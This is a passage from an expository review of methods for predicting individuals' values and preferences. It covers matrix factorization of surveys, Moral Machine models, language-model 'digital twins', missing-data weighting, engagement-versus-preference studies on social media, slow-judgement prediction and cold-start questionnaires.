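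*Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (Zhang, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) reported clearer structure in American political opinions. The researchers used matrix factorization to shorten surveys by asking each person only some of the questions and predicting their answers to the rest. Their main dataset had 64,600 people's answers to 38 questions from 2016. They estimated the questions' factors from half the people's answers and simulated the shorter survey on the other half.

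Four factors predicted better than two, and eight did no better than four. The first factor was mostly partisanship. The second separated popular policies from unpopular ones, and a model with question offsets would not need a factor for that. The third and fourth captured people who don't follow party lines, such as those who want both greener policies and restrictions on abortion. In the 2012 survey, the third and fourth factors were instead about isolationism and government finances, so a person's factors from one survey may not describe them well in another.

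Predictability also varied greatly between questions. Knowing a person's answers to five well-chosen questions helped most in predicting their views on immigration, abortion and the environment, and helped little with crime and the economy. For some questions, the error was close to that of random guessing even when all the person's other answers were known, though the error measure makes evenly split yes-or-no questions look especially hard to predict. All these questions concern national politics, where parties show people which opinions go together, so we shouldn't expect opinions to be as closely linked for values that no party campaigns on.

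Park and colleagues' data show that many loosely connected answers can together help predict another. Choosing the most common answer to each question was right 59.3% of the time. Decision trees trained on other participants, and given each person's demographics and all their other survey answers, were right 72.6% of the time. Participants gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time, so the trees closed about two-thirds of the gap between the most common answer and that benchmark. The result probably overstates how well the method predicts values, because the survey also asks about work and background, where one fact can nearly determine another.

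Some of the structure in a questionnaire may come from near-duplicate questions. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, tested this on two surveys of attitudes towards automated and light electric vehicles by comparing three language models with baselines that used the person's answer to the most similarly worded question. The language models mostly did better, but in one survey they did no better when they had few known answers. A collaborative filter can also benefit from near-duplicates, so high accuracy on a long questionnaire doesn't show that the filter could predict an answer on a new subject.

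### Predicting moral judgements from their features

A model can also predict moral judgements from features of each case. Over and Greenberg (2025) did this in *A Data-Driven Approach To Understanding Your Morality*, for Clearer Thinking, which makes tools for examining one's own beliefs. They wrote 323 short scenarios and had two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, score how strongly each one violated each of 38 principles, such as honesty. A person resolved substantial disagreements between the models. Then 359 people in the US each rated about 130 scenarios from 0 (not at all immoral) to 5 (extremely immoral).

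For each participant, the researchers fitted a separate regression that predicts a rating by multiplying the scenario's scores by the participant's weights and adding the results. This is not collaborative filtering, because the scenario scores come from the language models and the weights come only from that participant's own ratings. Once the list of principles is fixed, removing the other 358 people would not change the remaining participant's predictions. The method resembles the half of matrix factorization that holds the items' factors fixed and estimates the person's. It avoids the rotation problem because the factors have names from the start, but it needs many ratings from each person.

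Over and Greenberg reduced the 38 principles to 15 by dropping those that were vague, rarely used or of little help. On ratings they had held back, the median participant's R² was 0.47 and the mean was 0.38. R² is the share of the variation in a person's ratings that the predictions account for. The lower mean suggests the model did very badly for some people.

It is hard to say how much of that success comes from predicting how individuals differ. The scenarios range from a grandparent's kind lie to drugging and raping someone, and nearly everyone would rate the second as worse. A model could get a respectable R² from this kind of agreement alone, so the figure means little without comparison to a baseline that predicts each scenario's average rating.

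For 77% of the scenarios, some participants chose 0 and others chose 5, so there was disagreement to explain. One of the most divisive scenarios was about Poe, who cooks and eats their dog after a car kills it. Participants with positive weights for both impurity and social taboos rated it 4.2 on average, while those with zero weights for both rated it 1.5. The second group had only 15 people, and the comparison is partly circular if the regressions used participants' ratings of this scenario.

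More than half the participants needed eight or fewer of the 15 principles, and 14% had a weight of zero for dishonesty. Those 14% may still object to lying, because the principles overlap and a weight for unfairness can account for some of a person's objection to dishonesty.

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) used features too, but also drew on other people's answers. Its data came from the Moral Machine, a website that asks what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and someone will die either way. The paper described those at risk by features such as age, sex and whether they were crossing on a red light. The model gave each respondent a weight for each feature, added up the weighted features on each side, and turned the difference between the two totals into the probability that the respondent would make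 the car swerve.

The model assumes that a person's weights are probably close to their group's average, and learns which weights go together. If people who especially want to save infants also want to save pregnant women, one answer about an infant changes the estimate of both weights. The researchers fitted the model to eight of each person's judgements and tested it on another five. It beat models that gave everyone the same weights and one that fitted each person separately. Its accuracy rose as the number of respondents increased from 4 to 128. People's weights therefore differed enough to be worth estimating, and other people's answers helped to estimate them. But the website's dilemmas used a small set of characters and circumstances, which makes shared factors easier to find than in ordinary moral life.

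These models are additive, meaning that each feature raises or lowers the total by a fixed amount, regardless of what else is true. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, looked for cases where this goes wrong, using 15 million Moral Machine decisions. They pooled all respondents, so their results are about people in general. Their additive model gave each type of character a value and subtracted penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. They compared its predictions with those of a neural network, which can learn combinations of features, because the model's largest errors against the raw data were often noise. For example, 99% of respondents in one dilemma chose to kill four humans instead of four animals, while only 11 to 26% did in 44 similar dilemmas.

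The additive model's predictions differed most from the network's when a person was crossing illegally, an animal was crossing legally, and saving the person required the car to swerve. The additive model applied penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving, which together outweighed the extra value of a human life. It predicted that 64 to 75% of people would let the human die, but only 20 to 37% did. The researchers fixed this with a rule that favours humans over animals regardless of other circumstances. They then had to make an exception for criminals, whom respondents were less willing to save. In a follow-up experiment, people choosing between a human and a dog were 11 to 28% less likely to save the human if the human was a criminal.

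These and similar corrections together raised accuracy only from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the neural network's. A model can therefore get a whole class of cases backwards with little effect on its overall accuracy. This is a serious problem for a moral adviser, because people may well want its help with unusual cases.

### Prohibitions that no benefit outweighs

Suppose Frida believes that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, however many lives it would save. A survey asks her about saving one, two and five people, and she says no each time. An additive model might give each life saved a value of 1 and the killing a penalty of *K*, so that

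$$P(\text{Frida approves}) = \sigma(n-K)$$

where *n* is the number of lives saved. Any *K* well above 5 fits her answers. With *K* = 10, the model gives her a 0.7% chance of approving when the killing saves five people. That rises to 50% for ten people and more than 99.9% for twenty, although Frida would still say no.

Increasing *K* only raises the number of lives at which the model predicts an exception to her rule. If no case involves more than a million lives, a penalty well over a million would reproduce her rule exactly. But a much smaller penalty would also fit her three answers. Fitting procedures usually penalise large weights, and models like Kim and colleagues' also pull estimates for unusual people towards the group's average. Both effects lead the model to represent an absolute prohibition as strong reluctance.

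More questions about small numbers wouldn't solve this. Gustav, who would approve of the killing if it saved twenty people, gives the same three answers as Frida. We can tell them apart only by asking about a more extreme case or for their reasons.

Matrix factorization has a slightly different problem. It treats each question as a separate column, so if other people have answered a question about saving a thousand lives, it doesn't have to extrapolate from a question about saving five. But it predicts Frida's answer from the answers of people who responded to the other questions as she did, so if most of them are like Gustav, it will predict that she approves.

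A better model for Frida would first check whether an act is forbidden, and weigh its good and bad consequences only if it isn't. It would still have to learn what she forbids and whether she makes exceptions. Agrawal and colleagues call their rule about humans and animals a deontological principle, meaning one that doesn't depend on consequences, but their model adds it to the total with a finite weight instead of checking it first. Their pooled data also can't show whether the people who saved the human were following an absolute rule.

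Rating scales hide the same distinction. In Over and Greenberg's study, 18% of all ratings were 5, the maximum. Someone who gives betrayal a 5 may think that nothing could justify it, or only that it is very bad. The study's regression makes the same prediction in either case if all the other ratings are the same.

### Language models that imitate individuals

A language model can use information that doesn't fit in a table, such as Frida's explanation of why she would never kill. Researchers have tested whether this helps by giving a model a person's interview or survey answers and asking it to respond as that person would. They often call a model used this way a digital twin.

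Park and colleagues ran the most detailed test. A voice system interviewed each of their 1,052 participants on their lives and opinions for about two hours. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 5.5 different kinds of information about each person, withholding the person's answers to the target questions, and had it predict those answers. They also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews and answers.

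| Prediction on the General Social Survey | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0 |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3 |
| Claude, with demographics | 60.4 |
| Claude, with other survey answers | 69.3 |
| Claude, with the interview | 69.4 |
| Claude, with both | 72.8 |
| Decision trees trained on other participants | 72.6 |
| Qwen trained on other participants, with both | 75.2 |
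| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5 |

Demographics improved predictions almost not at all over guessing the most common answer, while what people said about themselves improved them a lot. Claude did about as well as the decision trees without seeing anyone else's answers to the target questions. Training on other people's answers still raised Qwen's accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. The trained Qwen reached only 62.2% when given demographics alone.

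Some of this success is closer to finding answers in the transcripts than to predicting them. The researchers removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answer to about one question in ten and grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

The models were much worse at predicting what people do. The participants also played five games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions based on both interview and survey were off by 0.29 on average, slightly worse than the 0.28 error from guessing each game's average choice for everyone. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. An accurate prediction of Ana's survey answers may therefore not help us predict whether she would take the job abroad.

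Results on less familiar questions are much weaker. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used twins based on people's answers to more than 500 questions. They gave the people and their twins the same 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the width of the scale, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a 1-to-7 scale scores 0.83.

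| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random responses) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (language model) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only 0.119 higher than the 0.629 that random responses score. The extra answers helped to rank people, as the correlations show, but hardly reduced the size of the errors. The correlation is the better measure of individual prediction here, because it compares different people's answers to the same question.

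The gap between the two studies probably reflects differences in the questions and models as well as in the information about each person. Park and colleagues used a newer model, and many of their target questions were close to what participants had discussed. Accuracy also depends on how the answers are presented to the model. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) used the dataset from which Peng and colleagues built their twins. Replacing the full survey transcript with a learned selection of relevant answers raised exact accuracy from 57% to 62% in one wave and from 56% to 63% in another. Evidently, the model had not used some of the useful information in the full transcript.

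Other 2026 studies also give mixed results:

- *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four language models, none of which beat a simple demographic lookup at predicting individuals' answers to the General Social Survey. All four were well below it on the World Values Survey.
- *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that predictions of people's personality scores often stayed close to the population's typical scores. Their average error could be low even when they said little about the individual.
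- Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, adapted language models to survey respondents by combining components that everyone shares with a small correction for each person, much as matrix factorization does. On four Pew opinion surveys, this beat the best non-personalised version by one to six percentage points. But on the General Social Survey, the highest score came from a model with no personal component.

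Researchers sometimes test simulated people by checking whether their average answers match the public's, but this is a different task from predicting each person's answers. Suppose 60% of people agree with a statement. If we make a random 60% of the simulated people agree, the average is right, but we predict only 52% of individuals correctly. If we make everyone agree, we get 60% of individuals right, but the simulated public is unanimous. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) warns that matching totals doesn't show that a simulation has preserved individual answers.

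The twins in Peng and colleagues' studies did not predict averages especially well either. Their average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error we would expect from asking only eight to ten people. In Park and colleagues' study, richer information reduced this kind of error from 0.31 standard deviations with demographics to 0.16 with interviews and surveys.

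Even so, the simulated people's opinions were more ideologically consistent than those of the real participants. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among the real participants, 0.38 in the simulations based on interviews and surveys, and 0.57 in those based on demographics. A researcher who used the simulations to check Converse's finding would therefore overestimate how closely people's opinions are related.

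## What recorded answers leave out and what they measure

The accuracy figures for value surveys and digital twins cover only questions that people answered, and someone may leave a question blank because of what they think. Even a recorded answer, such as a click or a hurried tick, may not reflect what the person values.

### Blanks that depend on the answer

Answers are missing not at random when the chance of seeing an answer depends on what it would have been. Suppose young people often skip a survey question about pensions because the subject bores them. If the young people who skip it hold the same views as those who answer, a model given everyone's age can still predict the missing answers. But if people skip the question because they oppose state pensions and don't want to admit it, the model will overestimate support for state pensions, even after accounting for age.

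Matrix factorization normally ignores why ratings are missing. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) tested whether that is safe, using 2006 data from Yahoo's online radio service, LaunchCast. Listeners normally chose which songs to rate, but the researchers had 5,400 of them also rate ten songs each, picked at random from a list of 1,000.

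High ratings were far rarer for the random songs than for the songs people had chosen to rate. In about 1,700 cases, a participant had already rated the same song, and the old and new ratings mostly agreed. The difference therefore came from which songs people chose to rate, not from stricter judging during the study.

The researchers also estimated how likely the service was to have a listener's rating of a song, depending on how many stars the listener would give it. The chance was 1.4% for one star, 1.1% for two, 2.7% for three, 6.3% for four and 22.5% for five, so a five-star opinion was sixteen times as likely to be in the data as a one-star opinion.

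In a questionnaire, 78% of listeners said they rate songs they hate "very often", compared with 37% for songs they feel neutral about and 94% for songs they love. One-star ratings were probably scarce because the service used people's ratings to help choose what to play, so listeners seldom heard songs they hated. A missing answer can therefore mean that someone never had the chance to answer or that they chose not to.

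Accounting for the reasons for the blanks improved predictions. Marlin and colleagues used a model that groups listeners with similar tastes. When the model didn't account for those reasons, its predictions for the random songs were off by 1.21 stars on average. Adding the estimated chances reduced the error to 0.71.

Blanks can also make a bad predictor look good in a test, as Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) showed in *Recommendations as Treatments*. They filled in a whole table of film ratings, then hid 95% of them, leaving high ratings visible more often than low ones. They compared two predictors that were right about most films. One wrongly predicted five stars for some films that people would give one star. The other wrongly predicted five stars equally often, but for films that people would give four. The first had a larger true average error, 0.102 stars against 0.026.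 But its error on the visible ratings was only 0.011, against 0.173 for the other, so the usual test would have favoured the worse predictor.

### Inverse-propensity weighting

Schnabel and colleagues correct for this with inverse-propensity weighting. They weight each answer by 1 divided by its propensity, the chance that we see it, so answers we are less likely to see count more.

Suppose 50 of 100 people approve of a practice and 50 disapprove. Approvers answer a question about it with probability 0.8 and disapprovers with probability 0.2, so we expect 40 approving answers and 10 disapproving ones, or 80% approval in the raw data. We can correct this by weighting each answer by one over the probability that it was given. Each approving answer then counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people and each disapproving answer as 1/0.2 = 5 people. Both groups now count as 50 people, which restores the true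 figure of 50%.

The same correction works for prediction errors. If the table has *N* cells and *P<sub>u,i</sub>* is the propensity of person *u*'s answer to question *i*, the weighted estimate of the average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{observed}}\frac{(r_{u,i}-\hat r_{u,i})^2}{P_{u,i}}$$

A cell with a propensity of 0.2 appears in this sum a fifth of the time and counts five times when it does. On average it counts once, as it would if we could see the whole table. In the test with the two flawed predictors, the weighted errors matched the true ones to three decimal places. A program can also train with the weights by minimising the weighted error plus the usual penalty on large factors.

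Schnabel and colleagues trained matrix factorization this way on the Yahoo ratings, and its average error on random songs fell from 1.15 stars to 0.81. They also had 290 people shop for a coat in a mock online store, then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. The error for coats fell much less, from 0.92 to 0.86. This may be because they estimated the propensities for coats from facts such as the shopper's age and the type of coat, whereas for songs they used some of the random ratings. Shoppers' choices may also have distorted the data less to begin with.

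Weighting makes the results noisier. In the example, 7 or 13 disapprovers could easily have answered instead of 10, which would have made the weighted approval rate 59% or 43%. The rarer an answer is in the data, the more the estimate depends on the few people who gave it.

### Unknown and zero propensities

We could correct the approval rate only because we knew the propensities. In a real survey, we would see only 40 approvals, 10 disapprovals and 50 blanks. True approval could be anywhere from 40%, if everyone who left the question blank disapproves, to 90%, if they all approve, and each figure implies different propensities. If we wrongly assumed that disapprovers answer with probability 0.4, weighting would give 67% approval.

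More answers of the same kind wouldn't help, so we need information from outside the data. The random songs provided this for Yahoo. When Marlin and colleagues had their program learn the propensities together with people's tastes, it did much worse than when they estimated the propensities from random songs, apparently because it treated nearly all the blanks as two-star ratings. Schnabel and colleagues estimated propensities for the coats from people's characteristics, which requires assuming that people's opinions don't affect whether they answer once those characteristics are accounted for. That assumption is least plausible when people are hiding an unpopular view. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, says that checking estimated propensities is still an open problem when people select what to rate.

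Rough estimates can still be useful. In Schnabel and colleagues' simulations, weighting never did worse than ignoring the problem, even with poor estimates. But those estimates came from small random samples of ratings, which we often can't get for moral questions.

Weighting fails completely if a propensity is zero. If no disapprover ever answers, the data contain only about 40 approvals, and no weight can turn them into evidence of disapproval. Schnabel and colleagues therefore assume that every cell has a nonzero chance of being observed.

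### Taboos, refusals and dilemmas nobody has faced

With a taboo question, the propensity probably depends on the answer. People who approve of something their neighbours condemn have a reason to skip the question, so a model trained on the remaining answers will underestimate how many people share their view. If the question is too dangerous to ask in some country, the propensity there is zero for everyone. A model could still fill in the country's answers using patterns from elsewhere, but we'd have no way to check them.

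People can also protect themselves by giving an acceptable answer instead of a true one. Weighting can't correct this, because it treats every recorded answer as true. It could even increase the error by giving extra weight to a false answer from a group that rarely responds.

A person who refuses to answer a question may have no answer to it. Frida, who believes that killing an innocent person is always wrong, might refuse to say how many lives saved would justify it. A model that treats her blank as a missing number will predict a number, even though her refusal was the best available evidence of her view. Survey designers can partly avoid this error by recording why people don't answer, and separating "I reject the question" from "I don't know" and "I'd rather not say".

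A person's choice is often missing from the data because they never had to make it. Someone who would never work for an arms manufacturer won't have to decide whether to report its misconduct. The people who do face that decision got there through earlier choices that reflect their values, much as LaunchCast's listeners had shaped what the station played. Using their decisions to predict what the first person would do means assuming that this person resembles people who took the job.

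We can ask people to imagine dilemmas they haven't faced and assign the questions at random, as in the Yahoo study. This removes the bias in which questions people get, but they can still skip questions. We also learn only what people say they would do, which may be a poor guide to what they would actually do.

### When clicks and preferences diverge

A platform with a complete record of what each person viewed may still draw the wrong conclusion about what that person wants. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping somebody will take the bowl away.

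Their model describes a user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. The user views items one at a time. With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability *q*. While interested, it gets an average value *v* from each item, and afterwards it gets nothing. Each item also takes time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere. If the user visits the platform at all, the averages are

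$$\text{items viewed}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \text{net benefit}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

In each formula, the first term covers the time when the reflective self is interested. The second covers the time when the user wants to leave but keeps going. The table shows the results when an item is worth 2 and the time it takes is worth 1.

| Content | *p* | *q* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
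|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to stop viewing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

Both changes to the content can double the length of a visit from five items to ten, but one doubles the benefit to the user and the other eliminates it. The platform can't tell from the length of the visit which has happened. If it keeps making the content harder to stop viewing, visits get longer until they are worth nothing to the user, who then abruptly quits. This can happen even if the platform cares only about its users' welfare.

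Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more tempting. For such content, longer visits are a good sign up to a point. Their model assumes that people can accurately judge whether a visit will be worthwhile and stay away if it won't, so it probably understates how long someone could keep using a platform they regret.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the difference on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting actions such as replying and retweeting. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

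Overall, users liked the ranked tweets very slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people said they wanted, and for politics it favored tweets they liked less.

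The researchers then selected the ten tweets each user most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that user had rated. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. This result is limited by the small pool of tweets, which may have included few polite ones from the other side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately as well as on impulse. Someone could also want to avoid opposing views but decide on reflection that they ought to see some, so what people say they want can differ from their considered judgement too.

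### Which actions reflect values

Some actions reveal a person's values better than others. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) measured how 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) prioritized the 19 values in a later version of Schwartz's theory. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from the users' feeds. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to express the users' own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own.

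The way people replied probably explains this. People's values correlated with the values in posts they liked or reposted at between 0.22 and 0.41, depending on the action and the user's political party. For posts they replied to, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. People often reply to posts they object to, and X gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A reply that objects to a post may be good evidence of a person's values, but a system that counts it as approval will learn the opposite. The system may then show the person more posts they object to, which would distort its future data.

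This explanation is tentative. The behavioral data included only 961 actions by 149 people, and 6.8% of those actions were replies. The researchers also didn't run an experiment to test whether replies caused the mismatch. X has changed its ranking since they collected their data in 2024. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product said that predicted replies had been the largest cause of infuriating posts in people's feeds, and that giving more weight to replies to friends had greatly reduced the problem.

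Better ratings of individual posts might not be enough either. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged a news feed as a whole, considering the balance of perspectives as well as the merits of each post. A rating matrix has a separate cell for each item, so it can't record a judgement about the whole feed.

People's choices between AI responses raise similar problems. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, point out that training treats a choice the same whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a passing preference. They analysed what the 1,500 participants in PRISM wrote when asked how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of participants, but some meant citing sources, others meant relying on experts, and a few wanted unpopular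 views. A rating of 5 for truthfulness would hide these differences. The written answers averaged only 40 words in a survey that typically took 13 minutes, so the researchers treat them as first thoughts rather than carefully considered positions.

### Predicting slow judgements from fast ones

Considered judgements are slow to collect, so Evans and colleagues tried to predict what people would conclude after more thought by combining many quick judgements with a few slow ones. They collected more than 25,000 judgements from over 800 people. Some questions asked whether a political claim was true, such as a senator's statement about job losses in Ohio. Others asked people to compare quantities using rough estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg.

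Participants gave the probability that each statement was true. For a political claim, they answered within 30 seconds, could revise their answer over the next 90 seconds, and then had up to six more minutes. They could search the web throughout. For the estimation questions, the three periods were 15, 60 and 180 seconds, and participants could not search the web.

The researchers hid some of the slow judgements and predicted them from the rest of the data. The table shows the average squared error, with probabilities running from 0 to 1.

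| Method | Political claims | Estimation questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.127 | 0.115 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.124 | 0.102 |
| Regression that ignores who answered | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Average answer to true or false statements, given the truth | 0.112 | 0.111 |

On political claims, matrix factorization was typically off by about 35 percentage points, compared with 37 for always guessing 50%. It did no better than a regression that pooled everyone's answers to a question, so using data on who was answering didn't improve its predictions. Removing 97% of the slow judgements from the training data raised its error on political claims only to 0.127. This small increase probably reflects how little people changed their answers, rather than showing that quick judgements are a good substitute for slow ones.

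Evans and colleagues attribute much of this to the dataset. Slow judgements were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. Half the participants answered five or fewer questions of each kind, so real differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. The researchers couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally good at the estimation questions. The answers also contained little information, since people usually gave true statements a probability between 60% and 100%. The dataset had fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, too few for the models to learn to recognise hard questions from their wording.

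All these questions were factual, so the result is limited evidence about values. When a question has a right answer, more research tends to bring people closer to it, and they differ mainly in what they know. On political claims, a predictor given the truth and the average answer to true and false statements beat every other method in the table. A predictor can't be given the right answers to moral questions in this way, and two people who think about one for a month could end up further apart. Collaborative filtering might then have more differences to learn from, but it would need slow judgements from many people.

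The researchers recommended using tasks that require more thought, collecting more answers from each person and including questions without a factual answer. They had tried asking scientists how useful machine-learning papers were for their own research, but too few volunteers took part. Ought, one of the organisations behind the project, says on its web page *Predicting Slow Judgments* that the app that collected the data has since closed.

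The closest later attempt seems to be by Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they would actually want to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained models to predict both answers for ten articles from people's responses to the other 42. In tests on people outside the training data, personalised predictions did better than non-personalised ones.

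The researchers then recommended articles to 6,488 new people. For 2,504 of them, the model's prediction of what they actually wanted to read differed from its prediction of what they ideally wanted.

| Outcome | Article they actually wanted | Article they ideally wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
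| Felt their time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |

A model can therefore learn to predict what people wish they wanted, and these predictions differ from those based on what tempts them. But people gave their ideal preferences on the spot, without the information and reflection that a considered judgement requires. Some may also have reported what they thought a sensible person would want. The model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips as an ideal choice and a paternity scandal as an actual one, and people may find it easier to say that they benefited from the tips than from the scandal.

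## Cold start for new people and new questions

Collaborative filtering needs some of a person's earlier answers and other people's answers to the question we want to predict. Researchers call it cold start when either is missing. A new person is an empty row in the rating matrix, and a new question is an empty column. Asking a new person a few questions starts to fill the row. Knowing more about the person doesn't help with a new question, because without any answers to it, we can't tell what kind of people agree.

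*Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations* (Schein, Popescul and colleagues, 2002) points out that pure collaborative filtering can't help with an item nobody has rated. The weighted average has no ratings to average. Matrix factorization still produces a prediction, but it is useless because there are no ratings to move the new question's factors away from zero, which leaves only the overall average plus the person's offset. Eva, who tends to answer 0.2 above an average of 3.0, gets a prediction of 3.2 for every new question, including two that contradict each other.

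When a new item has no ratings, a recommender can use a description of it instead. Schein and colleagues used the casts of new films, with a model that had learned which people watch films with which actors. They removed 331 of 1,682 films from a MovieLens dataset of 943 people, then tried to predict which of the removed films each person had rated. When the model had to recommend the same number of films to everybody, it scored 0.64 on a scale similar to AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. It was much worse at predicting whether people had liked the films, scoring 0.55. In a test that pooled everyone's predictions of liking, the best method was to use each person's own average rating, which gives the same prediction for every new film that person might see.

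### Starting from the average

For a new person, matrix factorization starts with a guess that they are average and moves away from it as answers come in. Suppose there is one factor, every question has a factor of 1, and the person answers every question one point above average. With a penalty of 4, the estimate of the person's factor *p* after *n* answers is the number that minimises

$$n(1-p)^2 + 4p^2$$

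Setting the derivative to zero gives *n*(1 − *p*) = 4*p*, so

$$p = \frac{n}{n+4}$$

The estimate is 0.2 after one answer, 0.5 after four and 0.8 after sixteen. The penalty has the same effect as adding four imaginary answers that are exactly average.

This caution makes sense because a single answer may be mostly noise. The best penalty is the variance of the noise in an answer divided by the variance of the factor across people, so a penalty of 4 is right when the noise has four times the variance of the factor. If people's answers were more reliable, the best penalty would be smaller and the estimate would move faster.

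An estimate of 0.2 could mean that someone is close to average, or that we have hardly asked them anything. We can tell these apart by tracking our uncertainty. If the factor has a standard deviation of 1 across people, our uncertainty about a new person also starts at 1. It falls to 0.89 after one answer, 0.71 after four and 0.45 after sixteen. Lee and colleagues do something similar for reward models. They keep the shared rewards fixed, and a neural network turns a new user's few choices into a range of possible weights instead of a single best guess.

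### Choosing the first questions

Some questions are more informative than others. If a question's factor is 2 instead of 1, the same person would answer it two points above average, and that one answer would move the estimate to 0.5. Reaching 0.5 with questions whose factor is 1 would take four answers.

In 2002, Rashid, Albert and colleagues, in *Getting to Know You*, studied which films a recommender should ask new users about. They give the example of a food recommender that asks whether someone likes vanilla ice cream. Most people do, so a yes says little about the person. Entropy measures how much we expect to learn from an answer:

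$$H = -\sum_k s_k \log_2 s_k$$

Here *s<sub>k</sub>* is the share of people who give answer *k*. A yes-or-no question that splits people evenly has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that 90% of people answer with yes has 0.47 bits.

Choosing films by entropy alone failed badly. Many of the most divisive films were obscure, so two people in a pilot study had to look through several hundred titles before finding ten they could rate. The researchers then tried other methods on 351 new MovieLens users, who saw pages of ten films until they had rated at least ten. The users in the last row had declined to try an experimental method, so that row is only a rough comparison.

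| How the site chose films to ask about | Average pages needed |
|---|---|
| Most-rated films | 1.9 |
| Films often rated by people who rated the same films as the user | 2.3 |
| Entropy combined with number of ratings | 4.0 |
| Mostly random | 7.0 |

More ratings didn't always lead to better predictions. In simulations with past users, the second method found about 57 films that a user could rate, but its predictions of their other ratings were about as bad as those from random selection, which found only eight. Rashid and colleagues suspect that the method kept choosing similar films. If someone likes one *Star Trek* film, their ratings of the rest add little information. Choosing films by a combination of entropy and popularity gave the most accurate predictions, with popularity alone close behind.

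Most people can answer a moral question, such as one about assisted dying, without the prior experience they would need to rate a film. We can therefore choose divisive questions with less risk of getting no answer, although people may skip the ones that feel too personal. A question that splits the population evenly has the maximum entropy, but it helps predict people's other views only if the split is related to them.

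In an adaptive questionnaire, each question depends on the answers so far. The system estimates the person's factors, selects the remaining question that would most reduce the uncertainty in that estimate, and updates the estimate after each answer. A question about religious schools may be informative at first but redundant once someone has said how religious they are. *Towards Conversational Recommender Systems* uses a latent factor model this way to choose what to ask a new user about restaurants.

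Voting advice is the closest application to values. The Swiss platform Smartvote compares voters' answers to political questions with candidates' answers. According to the University of Zurich, the full questionnaire has over 70 questions, and a version with around 30 gives worse advice. *Fast and Adaptive Questionnaires for Voting Advice Applications* (Bachmann, Sarasua and Bernstein, 2024) found that recommendations from condensed versions were less than 40% accurate. It proposed choosing the questions adaptively so that voters could stop early and still get useful advice.

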